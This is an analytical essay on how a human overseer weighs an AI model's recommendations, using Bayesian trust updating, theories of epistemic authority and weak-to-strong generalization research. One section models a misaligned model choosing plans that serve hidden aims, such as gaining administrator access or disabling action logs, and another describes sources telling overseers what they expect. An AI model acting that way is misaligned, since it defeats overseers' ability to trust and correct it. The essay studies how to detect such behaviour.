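The choice also depends on the stakes. Compared with plan A, plan B gains nine hours if it is the better plan and loses eleven if it isn't, so B is worth choosing only if the engineer is more than 55% confident that it is better. On her own judgment she is 50% confident, so she picks A.

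| Adviser's credence in B | Better plan | Hours gained if the adviser decides | Hours gained if the engineer hears the credence and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | B | +9 | +9 |
| 60% | B | +9 | 0 |
| 60% | A | −11 | 0 |
| 0% | A | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | +1.75 | +2.25 |

Letting the adviser decide gains the engineer an average of 1.75 hours over deciding without it, even though the adviser is overconfident. She does better still if she hears its credence first, because she can then correct it for overconfidence and reject B when the adviser says 60%. But if she sees only that the adviser picked B, she can't tell the certain case from the two doubtful ones. B gains an average of 2.3 hours across those three cases, so she should accept it.

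### Information the expert lacks

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert deserves deference because it has more information, and an analyst expert deserves it because it is better at judging what information shows. Elga draws much the same distinction, using the example of a weather forecaster. He shouldn't adopt her opinion if she has all the data but is too drunk to judge it well. He also shouldn't adopt it if she is sober and gives rain a 5% chance, but lacks the information that he has been secretly seeding the clouds.

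In the cloud-seeding case her judgment is still sound, so her opinion remains useful. Elga proposes to treat her as a guru, and to believe what she would believe if she had his extra information K:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | K)

An engineer with private evidence is in the same position. Suppose the model starts out neutral between the plans, has evidence separate from hers, and is right 90% of the time. When it picks B, its credence in B is 90%, but hers rises from 30% to only 79%. This violates total trust, which requires her credence to be at least 90% when the model's is.

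Whether the gap matters depends on the stakes. In a hundred migrations like this one, the model picks B in 34, rightly in 27 and wrongly in 7. If a right choice of B gains a day and a wrong one loses a day, letting the model decide gains 20 days compared with always using A. But if a wrong choice of B loses five days, B is worth choosing only when the credence that it is right exceeds 83%. The model's credence is 90%, so it still picks B, and letting it decide loses 8 days over the hundred migrations compared with always using A. If she had first given the model her evidence, its credence would have been 79%, and it would have picked A.

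Telling the model about evidence it lacked is better than guessing how that evidence would have changed its choice. Suppose the two failed migrations that the engineer never mentioned to the model were staged, and she counts both against plan B. A better analyst might notice that both failed because of an outdated driver that plan A would also use. If she adjusts the model's choice by her own reading of the failures, she is relying on her own analysis where the model's is better.

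Elga thinks it is rarely right to defer completely to an adviser, even for someone who has no information that the adviser lacks. If his forecaster predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because nobody is certain of being able to recognise a good one.

### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Philosophers who study testimony debate the related question of whether someone who hears an authority's view should set aside their own reasons or weigh them together with that view.

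Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's view replaces a person's own reasons for a belief. She adapted this idea, which she calls preemption, from Joseph Raz's work on political authority, and Lackey (2018) explains it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. When a driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, she still wants to get home and fears a fine, but those reasons no longer count toward her decision. On the opposing total evidence view, the authority's word is one more piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, perhaps a very strong one.

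The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the authority is right more often than you are, and you give its view extra weight without always following it. You do as well as the authority when you follow it, but you still make mistakes at your old rate when you don't. Raz concludes that only complete deference brings you up to the authority's level. The engineer and the model disagree on 34 migrations in a hundred. If she sided with herself in half of those, with no way to tell which ones she had right, she would be right in about 80 of the hundred, ten fewer than if she had always followed the model.

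Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green three-quarters of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right in 75% of trials. People tend to bet on green in three-quarters of trials, which makes them right in only 62.5%.

But Raz adds the condition that there is no other relevant information, and overseers usually have some. The engineer is surer of some plans than of others. Suppose that in 20 of the hundred migrations she is 95% confident, her confidence is calibrated, and her evidence is separate from the model's. She is then right in 19 of those 20, and the model is right in 18. If she keeps her own view there and follows the model in the other 80, she is right in 91 migrations, one more than if she followed it throughout. This gain is small and easily lost. If she were right in only 17 of the 20, she would be right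 in only 89 overall.

A defender of preemption can answer that the model was never an authority on those 20 migrations, since the overseer was the better judge of them. That answer preserves the principle, but to find out where the model is an authority, the overseer has to use the same reasons that preemption requires her to set aside.

Lackey makes a similar point with the example of a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and is told by him that women are morally inferior to men. If his opinion replaces all her own reasons, she has no grounds left for rejecting it. A defender of preemption can reply that she can comply with it either by deferring or by ceasing to regard him as an authority. This seems right. If an engineer is 99% sure that the model is competent, and even surer that nobody should delete the only backup before a migration, she should stop believing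 the model is competent when it recommends deleting that backup. But her own view of the question has then again determined whether she defers.

Lackey's other objection concerns people who grow up in a corrupt community. They may conscientiously judge that its leaders are reliable, because the community taught them how to judge. An overseer who learned most of what she knows about databases from the model would have the same difficulty noticing its errors.

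Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that such objections are more serious for AI than for human authorities. A strong general record encourages users to assume that the AI has already considered whatever they know. AI systems can shape what people read, and so the standards by which people judge AI. They also lack the signs that reveal when a human expert is failing, such as hesitation or visible gaps in reasoning. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis loses her reasons without gaining new ones. Language models can express doubt and give reasons when asked, which weakens these last two points, but both still apply fully when a model gives a choice without reasons.

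Lange concludes that an AI's output should contribute to the user's reasons without replacing them. He recommends deferring by default to a system that has proved itself, but withholding or revisiting that deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has been shown to work, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a person or AI of comparable reliability disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. The engineer has such reasons if she never mentioned the failed migrations. Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the standard for default deference.

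If none of the four conditions holds, the user defers, so this advice is hard to tell apart from preemption. If one does hold, she learns that she should reconsider but not how far to move. Lange also argues that his view keeps experts in practice and gives humans a reason to stay in control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. Those are good reasons to keep engineers thinking about migrations, but they aren't evidence that the user's credence about this migration will be more accurate if she gives her own reasons some weight. Ward (2016) finds only a weak form of deference suitable for English courts, because reliance on experts has to be open to public justification. An engineer who must explain a lost database to her company's customers has a similar obligation.

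Much of the dispute goes away if a reason can belong to the total evidence and still carry no weight. For example, Kong and colleagues give zero weight to a person's opinion when the AI already has her evidence. The AI's beliefs then epistemically dominate hers, meaning that once she knows its credence, her own adds nothing. In that case, anyone who weighs the total evidence correctly will do what preemption recommends. If she knows only which option the AI chose, but not its credence, her own evidence still affects how strongly she should favour B, because it helps her guess how confident the AI was.

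The overseer will seldom be certain that the model has all her evidence and weighs it well. If it does, its choice of B should raise her credence in B from 30% to 84%, as before. Suppose she is 80% sure that it does, and thinks that otherwise its choice is no evidence about B and she should stay at 30%. Her credence in B should then be 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 73%. But the 80% has to be her confidence in the model after she has seen it pick B, because picking a plan that looked clearly worse to her can lower that confidence.

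## Revising beliefs about the options and about the model together

When the model picks B, the engineer learns something about both the model and the plans. A poor judge picks worse plans more often than a good one does, so a pick that looks bad to her is some evidence that the model is a poor judge. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) illustrates this with someone who tells you that the Earth is flat. You should come to think it slightly more likely that the Earth is flat, but also think the speaker less reliable.

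The engineer can judge the model by the opinion it disputes without circular reasoning, as long as she treats both which plan is better and how good the model is as unknown, and applies Bayes' rule to every combination of the two. She could instead wait and score the model against outcomes, which is how laboratories know how reliable pregnancy tests are, but neither migration has happened yet. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that outcomes are often unavailable, and that a listener then has only her present, uncertain beliefs to compare a report with.

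### A perfect judge or a coin-flipper

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, give the simplest way to do this. They ask how much a scientist should believe a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. They assume that the instrument either always reports the truth or is no better than a randomizer, that the scientist doesn't know which, and that whether the instrument works is independent of whether the hypothesis being tested is true.

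Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that the model is a perfect judge of migrations. Otherwise it flips a fair coin. As before, she gives B a 30% chance of being better. There are two ways in which the model can end up picking B:

- It is a perfect judge and B is better, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- It is a coin-flipper and the coin came up B, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. B is better in 0.03 of this and A in 0.07.

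The total is 0.34. B is better in 0.27 of it, so her credence in B rises to 79%. The model is a perfect judge in 0.24 of it, so her trust falls from 80% to 71%. In general, if b is her prior credence in B, T her prior trust and a the chance that a coin-flipper picks B:

new credence in B = b[T + a(1 − T)] / [bT + a(1 − T)]

new trust = bT / [bT + a(1 − T)]

Suppose she had given B only a 1% chance. The probability of the first route falls to 0.008, while the coin still comes up B just as often. Her credence in B rises to 8%, but her trust in the model falls to 7%, because 93% of the cases in which the model would pick B are coin flips.

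The 79% is the same figure that the two-option rule gave for a model with 90% accuracy, because a source that has an 80% chance of being perfect and is otherwise right half the time is right 90% of the time overall. Although the engineer now trusts the model less, she shouldn't lower the 79% further, because it already includes that loss of trust. She now sees a 71% chance that the model is a perfect judge, which would make B certainly better, and a 29% chance that it is guessing at random, which would leave her at 30% for B. Weighted by those chances, the average is 79%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) derives this form for any two theories of how a source works. The listener works out what she would believe under each theory, then averages the results using her revised trust in the theories.

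They also show that trust falls when the report was more likely under the alternative theory than under the trusted one. In the coin-flipper model, that happens whenever b is less than a. If the coin is fair, trust falls every time the model picks the option the overseer rated worse, because she gave that option less than a 50% chance of being better. But a bad model may not behave like a fair coin. If a bad model mostly repeats whatever plan the overseer seems to like, and picks B only 10% of the time, then a choice of B raises her trust from 80% to 92% and her credence in B to 95%. If a bad model would pick B 90% of the time, the same choice lowers her trust to 57% and raises her credence in B to only 70%. So to judge what a disagreement shows about the model, she needs some idea of what a bad model would have done.

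### A second choice

Asking the same model again helps, but asking a different model helps more. Suppose the first model picks B a second time, and an unreliable model would have flipped a new coin. The engineer's credence in B then goes from 79% to 88%, and her trust in the model recovers to 83%. If instead a different model that she trusts equally picks B, and its reliability and coin flips are independent of the first model's, her credence in B goes to 97% and her trust in the first model to 86%. Bovens and Hartmann found that hearing an answer twice from the same source can be better evidence than hearing it from two sources. This happens when the source starts with little trust and would rarely have given the answer at random, because the repetition shows that it probably isn't guessing. The exact condition is that (1 − a)(1 − T) is more than one half, where a is the probability that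 a guessing source gives this answer and T is the initial trust in the source.

The correct way to handle repeated picks is to go back to the original beliefs and apply Bayes' rule to all the picks at once. Suppose the engineer instead writes down two numbers after the first pick, 79% for B and 71% for trust, and puts them back into the formulas when the second pick arrives. She would get 96% for B instead of 88%, because the two numbers leave out the link between her beliefs about the plan and about the model. If the model is a perfect judge, B must be better. When she treats the two beliefs as separate, she again gives some probability to a perfect judge having picked the worse plan, which the first pick had already ruled out. The second pick then rules it out again. Merdes and colleagues explain that this kind of step-by-step updating also makes the result depend on the order in which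 reports arrive.

### Sources that reliably mislead

The least accurate source that Bovens and Hartmann allow is a coin-flipper, which is right 50% of the time. The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a model in which a source's accuracy can be anything from 100% down to 0%, where the source is always wrong. The listener spreads her credence over this range. When the source picks B, she multiplies the weight on each possible accuracy x by the chance that a source of that accuracy would have picked B, xb + (1 − x)(1 − b), and rescales the weights to add up to one. Her credence in B follows the two-option rule, with her average estimate of the source's accuracy in place of r.

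If that average is below 50%, the model's choice of B is evidence for A. An engineer who gives B a 30% chance of being the better option and expects the model to be right 40% of the time should lower her credence in B to 22% when the model picks it.

Olsson's model can also imply a very different loss of trust from the coin-flipper model. If the engineer starts with weights proportional to x⁸, which favour high accuracies and average 90%, her credence in B ends up the same as in the coin-flipper model, at 79% in the milder case and 8% when she gave B a 1% chance. But the accuracy she expects of the AI model on the next migration falls from 90% to only 89% and 83% in those two cases, compared with 85% and 54% in the coin-flipper model. The difference comes entirely from what she thought a bad AI model might be like. One startling choice can persuade her that this model is useless if she thinks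 models are either superb or useless, but if she thinks they differ by degrees, the choice is more likely to be one of the occasional mistakes that any good model makes.

A listener who can represent a misleading source may still fail to recognise one. Merdes and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, in which listeners received ten reports from the same source and at first expected it to be right two-thirds of the time. If they started out 50-50 about the claim, neither kind of listener discovered that a source was systematically wrong, and both did about as well as a listener who never revised her trust. The first false report moved them toward the falsehood, so the later ones agreed with what they believed and made the source seem reliable. Telling the listeners how often such claims are true helped those who used Olsson's model, but large errors remained. An overseer who has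 no firm views about migrations and initially trusts the model a little could be misled in the same way.

### How people revise trust

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments with short written scenarios to test whether people revise both beliefs. In one scenario, some participants read that Michael says valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, while others read that he recommends plenty to drink. Michael is a clinical nurse specialist in some versions and a drug addict in others. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and were not told whether the claims were true.

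| Experiment | People | What they rated | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 99 | The claim, before and after learning who made it | +1.84 with a reliable source, −0.72 with an unreliable one |
| 2a | 79 | The same | +2.23 with a reliable source, −1.73 with an unreliable one |
| 1b | 131 | The source, before and after reading the claim | +0.45 after an expected claim, −1.12 after an unexpected one |
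| 2b | 79 | The same | +0.51 after an expected claim, −0.20 after an unexpected one |

The last figure is too uncertain to count as a fall, since the 95% interval runs from −0.64 to +0.22. So an expected claim raised trust both times, but an unexpected claim clearly lowered it only once. In the fifth experiment, 416 people rated a neutral claim by a source without being asked about its reliability. Some had first read an expected claim by the same source, some an unexpected one, and the rest no earlier claim. Those who had read an expected claim found the neutral one 0.64 points more convincing than those who had read an unexpected claim. People had apparently revised their opinion of the source unprompted and applied it to the source's next claim.

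Collins and colleagues take the drop in belief after an unreliable source as support for Olsson's model, because a source who answers at random should not change belief. But participants first rated the claim with no source attached, and may have imagined an ordinary speaker. When they learned that it came from a drug addict, they could have withdrawn the trust they had placed in that speaker, without thinking that drug addicts tend to say the opposite of the truth.

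In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) observed both revisions in the same people. They asked 100 participants how likely a British stock market crash was within six months, and the average answer was 29%. An economist then predicted one with complete certainty. Participants raised their estimate of a crash and lowered their rating of the economist's reliability, and the engineer should revise in the same way. When two more economists made the same prediction, the first one's reliability rating recovered. It fell again when participants learned that all three had studied at the same school, which was known for sloppy teaching.

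Some evidence suggests that people treat AI models similarly. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) reports three randomized experiments in which people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more the more it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. That changed once they had seen overall performance figures. This result and the scenario experiments show that people revise their trust in roughly the right direction, but not that they revise it by the right amount. If the overseer is confident in a wrong judgment, she will distrust the model when it correctly disagrees with her.

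### Knowledge, error and misalignment

The coin-flipper represents an incompetent model, but a misaligned model may be highly competent and may choose B deliberately. Merdes and colleagues note that one could extend Bovens and Hartmann's model to cover reliable sources, randomizers and liars. For the engineer, a more useful division is between an aligned model that picked B because B is better, an aligned model that picked B by mistake, and a misaligned model.

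What follows is an illustration. Its inputs are invented, not measured. Let p again be her credence in A, and r the accuracy of an aligned model. Let m be her prior credence that the model is misaligned, and q the chance that a misaligned model would pick B, whichever plan is better. The three explanations then have these weights:

- knowledge: (1 − m)(1 − p)r
- error: (1 − m)p(1 − r)
- misalignment: mq

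Once the model has picked B, the probability of each explanation is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The credence that B is better is the probability of knowledge plus the small chance that B is better even though a misaligned model chose it. In every row of the table, the engineer starts with a 5% credence that the model is misaligned.

| Credence in A before | Accuracy if aligned | A misaligned model picks B | Knowledge | Error | Misalignment | B is better |
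|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | half the time | 74% | 19% | 7% | 76% |
| 70% | 99% | half the time | 90% | 2% | 8% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | always | 6% | 62% | 33% | 6% |
| 99% | 99% | always | 14% | 14% | 73% | 14% |

In an ordinary disagreement, the possibility of misalignment makes little difference. The engineer was 70% confident in A, and her credence in B rises to 76%, compared with 79% if she ignored that possibility. Her credence that the model is misaligned rises from 5% to 7%. She would be overreacting if she treated every such disagreement as a warning sign.

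If the engineer was instead 99% sure that A was better, and a misaligned model would always pick B, the probability of misalignment rises to 33%, though a mistake is still the most likely explanation. If an aligned model's accuracy is 99% rather than 90%, the probability rises to 73%. Such a model would hardly ever pick a plan that is so clearly worse, so a mistake is no longer a likely explanation. Greater capability therefore gives the engineer more reason to trust the model's choice when the options seem close, but more reason to suspect misalignment when the choice looks absurd.

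The last two rows also show that the overseer can become both more confident in B and more suspicious of the model. When an aligned model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the probability that B is better rises from 6% to 14%, and the probability of misalignment rises too, because the choice is less likely to be an aligned model's mistake. Even if an aligned model never made mistakes, there would be an 84% chance that this model was misaligned and only a 17% chance that B was better. Arbital's claim that an efficient agent's choice should overrule any contrary opinion of the overseer's assumes that the agent shares her aims. If she is initially 99% sure of A, a 5% doubt about that assumption is enough that she shouldn't defer to the model.

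A figure like 73% depends heavily on the 5% she started with. If she starts at 1%, the last row gives 34%. METR's runs with o3 show that training can give a model an aim other than the user's, but they don't show how often this has happened in models like hers.

The conclusion depends even more on whether her 99% confidence is justified. If the plans she is 99% sure are better turn out to be better only 90% of the time, the same choice by the same model implies a 33% chance that the model is misaligned and a 65% chance that B is better. That correction alone would move her from thinking the model is probably misaligned to thinking its choice is probably right. An overseer who hasn't checked how often she is right when she feels nearly certain should be slow to conclude from that certainty that the model is misaligned.

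The calculation also assumes that her evidence is separate from the model's. Suppose instead that the model has all her evidence and weighs it correctly. An aligned model then picks B only when its credence in B is above 50%. If her 99% confidence in A is calibrated, B is better in only 1% of the cases where she is that confident, so an aligned model can pick B in at most 2% of them. If a misaligned model would always pick B, the probability of misalignment is at least 72%. An aligned model's disagreement is more persuasive when the model has already taken her evidence into account, but an extreme disagreement is also more suspicious, because an aligned model that knew how strong the case for A was would rarely pick B.

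The three explanations leave out misunderstanding, which can happen even with a competent model. A model that takes "safest" to mean the least downtime will pick B every time, however accurate it is. If the last row includes a 5% prior chance of this, taken from the share for an aligned model that understood the request, misalignment and misunderstanding each have a posterior probability of 42%. The engineer can distinguish them to some extent by restating the task. This takes little effort, so it would be unreasonable to accuse the model of having another aim without trying it first.

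### Which choices should raise suspicion

All of these results come from one likelihood ratio, the chance that a misaligned model would pick B divided by the chance that an aligned model would. When the engineer was 70% confident in A, a misaligned model had a 50% chance of picking B and an aligned model with 90% accuracy had a 34% chance, so the odds of misalignment rose by about half. When she was 99% confident, the chances were 100% for the misaligned model and 10.8% for the aligned one, so the odds rose about ninefold.

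Choosing B is therefore more suspicious if B serves another aim the model could plausibly have. Plan B might score well on the automated uptime test, leave the model with administrator access to the new server, or switch off the log of its actions during the copy. But suppose the uptime test favoured plan A, so that a misaligned model would pick B only 10% of the time. Choosing B would then be some evidence that the model wasn't trying to score well on the test, and would lower the engineer's probability of misalignment from 5% to 1.5%.

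It also matters whether an aligned model could easily have made the mistake. Error is a poor explanation if B's flaw is obvious and lies in an area where the model is normally excellent, but a good one if the flaw involves something the model often gets wrong or a fact about the company that nobody told it. A flaw that would show up only months later, or that the overseer cannot check, is more worrying than one that would show up the next morning, because a model that was pursuing another aim and expected a review would have reason to avoid flaws that would be found quickly.

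The number of alternatives also affects how strongly the choice of B suggests misalignment. Suppose there were twenty plans, B had a 1% chance of being the best, and an aligned model with 90% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly over the other plans. It would pick B only 1.4% of the time. If a misaligned model would always pick B, the choice would raise the probability of misalignment to 79%, compared with 33% when there were only two plans. Real mistakes don't spread evenly, because a plan that looks better than it is will attract more of them. Even so, an apparent mistake deserves a closer look if the model has picked the only one of twenty plans that gives it administrator access.

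Noor and Yang describe an everyday case of the same effect. You receive a text from your sister's number asking for money. If she often texts you, you may well believe that she needs it. If she normally calls, you may suspect a scam. A request she really sent by text could be equally good evidence of need in both cases, but if she rarely texts, a scam becomes a better explanation of the message. They add that the unusual text could instead suggest real need if you think she would text only in an emergency. Similarly, if a model normally follows the company's standard procedure and suddenly departs from it, the overseer should ask what else could have produced that choice, without assuming a sinister cause.

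Hindsight can make the engineer set q too high. Once she has seen the model pick B, she can probably think of a hidden aim that B would serve, and for that aim the chance of picking B is 100%. But q has to cover every aim a misaligned model might have had, including those that would have led it to pick A. Noor and Yang treat a listener with several rival theories this way, averaging the theories according to how likely each one is. If ten aims are equally plausible and only one of them favours B, q is 10%, and the 73% in the last row of the table falls to 21%. It is best to write down which choices would be suspicious before asking the model, while she has no particular choice to explain.

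### What distrust of surprises does to the source

Two overseers who disagree about the plans will draw opposite conclusions about the model from the same choice. In the coin-flipper model, the engineer who gave B a 30% chance lowers her trust from 80% to 71% when the model picks B. A colleague who also starts at 80% but gave B a 70% chance raises hers to 85%. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, use this to explain why people rate news sources that agree with them more highly. In one survey they cite, nearly 30% of conservatives but fewer than 15% of liberals believed all or most of what Fox News said, and the pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. Even a reader who cares only about the truth, and not about hearing her own opinions, can rate sources this way. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, she will reasonably suspect that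 the newspaper has poor information.

An overseer who underrates the model tends to become surer of whatever she already thought. Suppose the model is right 98% of the time, but the engineer treats it as right 90% of the time. If she starts out 70% confident that A is the better plan, she moves to 95% when the model picks A and to 21% when it picks B. Weighted by how often the model picks each plan, her confidence in A averages 72%, even though A is no more likely to be the better plan than before. Noor and Yang show that this drift occurs whenever a source is more accurate than the listener's alternative theory of it, if the listener starts out confident enough. She discounts unwelcome reports too much because each one also lowers her trust in the source.

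The source may respond to this as well. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a news firm profits from a reputation for quality. A high-quality firm always knows the truth and reports it. An ordinary firm gets a signal that is usually right, and can report something else. In the migration example, the engineer is 70% confident in A, so a perfect judge would pick A in 70 of a hundred cases. An honest judge with 90% accuracy would pick A in only 66, because it would wrongly pick B in seven cases and wrongly pick A in three. Picking B would therefore suggest that it is ordinary. To protect its reputation, it has to pick A in 70 cases too, which means picking A in about 12% of the cases where it thinks B is better. If the engineer were 85% confident in A, it would have to do so in about 32% of them. Everyone, including the source, could be better off if it reported honestly.

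The engineer should give a choice of B as much weight as before, because the judge in this example never picks B when it thinks A is better. She should give less weight to agreement. If an honest judge with 90% accuracy picks A, her credence in A should rise from 70% to 95%, but if the judge may be telling her what she expects, it should rise only to 91%. The model concerns newspapers, but the same incentive exists wherever a source gains from being thought accurate by people who cannot check. An AI model trained on overseers' approval could learn to tell them what they expect without any concern for its reputation.

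Independent feedback weakens the pressure, because a source that gives the expected answer against its own evidence risks exposure if the engineer may later find out which plan was better. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that the slant shrinks as feedback becomes more likely and disappears once feedback is likely enough, even if it is not certain. Competing news outlets can supply this feedback by exposing one another's errors, but slant may persist if one owner controls all the outlets. The theory predicts little slant in weather forecasts, which readers can check the next day, and more in reports on a distant war or the effects of a tax, where the truth comes out late or never.

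## How often the stronger model is right when it disagrees

The engineer has been assuming that the model picks the better plan 90% of the time. To replace that assumption with evidence, she most needs to know how often a model like hers is right when it disagrees with someone like her. Few studies report that figure. Most compare how people and models perform separately, or count how often two judges make the same mistake, so she has to infer the figure from their results.

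### A task on which a model's choices beat experts'

The strongest models now do better than experts at choosing which AI experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. The test-taker, a person or a model, describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding model runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result, and the test-taker decides what to try next. The test has eight open-ended research problems, on topics such as curating training data, and allows 40 hours of computing time per attempt. The 24 experts had research experience related to their problems. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best expert attempt was the standard for comparison.

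Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), reaching the same score in less than half the computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A model's efficiency often differed by orders of magnitude from one problem to another, so that average doesn't mean an expert should defer on every problem. The average also doesn't show how often the model was right in a disagreement, because the experts and the model never had to choose between the same two experiments. A model can reach a good result sooner even if an expert would have been right to reject some of its choices. One weakness was judging whether a small improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by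 chance, whereas another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to find out.

The test-takers could also score an attempt within minutes, while the engineer won't know how a migration went until it is over. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. This suggests that some of the model's advantage came from quick feedback, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had worked with the scores.

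Models do worse at judging research proposals before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. But the test treats the experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with their settled view, even if the proposal it chose would have led to better research. The scores therefore can't show how often a model is right to disagree with experts.

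### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could check which model was right when the two disagreed.

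When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks labelled by a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half of the gap in accuracy between that supervisor and a version of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. A student model that only imitated its supervisor would have closed none of it. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although the training rewarded copying. Burns and colleagues caution that models may improve less on human supervisors, because future models may find human errors easier to imitate than these students found a small model's errors.

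With two options, the student's record in disagreements follows from its lead in accuracy:

share of disagreements the student wins = ½ + (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (2 × rate of disagreement)

A student that is more accurate than its supervisor therefore wins more than half of their disagreements, but possibly not many more. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report enough figures for a rough estimate. Across 12 pairs of small models and 15 tasks, the supervisors were right in 79.2% of cases and the students they had trained in 82.5%. Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student on correct answers, to see what it could do. Going by their averages, that version was right and the supervisor wrong in about 10% of cases, and the supervisor's own student was right in 71.9% of those. The student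 was therefore right where its supervisor was wrong in at least 7.2% of all cases. Since it was only 3.3 points more accurate overall, it must also have been wrong where its supervisor was right in at least 3.9%. That means it won at most about 65% of the disagreements, well below the 79% the engineer has been using. These students were less accurate than their supervisors before the training, so a model with a larger lead should do better.

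### When disagreement guarantees improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it. Their theorem is about numerical predictions, and it measures both error and disagreement by the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

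Suppose the engineer's estimates of how long migrations take are typically off by 5 hours, and a model trained on those estimates typically differs from them by 4 hours. Squaring both numbers and subtracting gives 25 − 16 = 9, so the model's estimates are typically off by at most 3 hours.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem that treats the supervisor's predictions, the student's predictions and the truth as three points. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable and that the set of reachable points is convex, so the straight line from the student to the truth stays inside it. If the angle at the student's point were less than 90 degrees, a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already as close as it can get.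 The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

The student improves on its supervisor because it can represent the truth but can't fully reproduce the supervisor's errors. If it could match every label, it would never disagree and would gain nothing. But a student that is too simple to represent the truth can disagree a lot and be worse than its supervisor. Suppose two migrations take 9 hours and 1 hour, and the engineer estimates 8 and 2. A model that learns from her estimates but has to give the same answer for both would settle on 5. It differs from her by 3 hours each time, but it is off by 4 hours while she is off by only 1.

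Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately if the student can get close to the truth and sees enough examples. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to classification, which is closer to choosing between plans. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) argues that assuming the student can represent the truth doesn't explain why students usually need to be larger than their supervisors to improve on them. In its version of the formula, the gain is at least the disagreement minus another term, so a gain isn't guaranteed if that term is large enough. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that such theories typically don't show that practical training methods will produce the gain.

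Sometimes the student does not improve on its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors that have learned misleading patterns from their data. If the frequency of those patterns differs between the supervisor's training data and the examples it labels, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited examples. An outdated driver caused the engineer's two staged migrations to fail, and those failures could mislead a model trained on her ratings in the same way. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) predicts that students never improve in some settings, and its simulations support this prediction.

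Better training methods can help a great deal, but they don't transfer reliably. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then spent five days devising their own methods and recovered 97%. However, the agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring against the correct answers, and an overseer who doesn't know those answers couldn't offer that. The researchers also tried two methods on other tasks, maths and code. One worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the student's own initial answers, which were much weaker there. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a full-sized Claude model, the model's score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

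The engineer's model didn't learn about migrations from her ratings, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. If the model often disagrees with her, it may have knowledge she lacks, or it may be leaving out something she takes into account.

### Whether overseers and models make the same mistakes

Other studies confirm that models share more mistakes with one another than with people. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to detect synthetic images in legal evidence. The correlation between two models being right about the same image was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between a model and the human judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.3, the engineer's model would be right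 in 89% of their disagreements.

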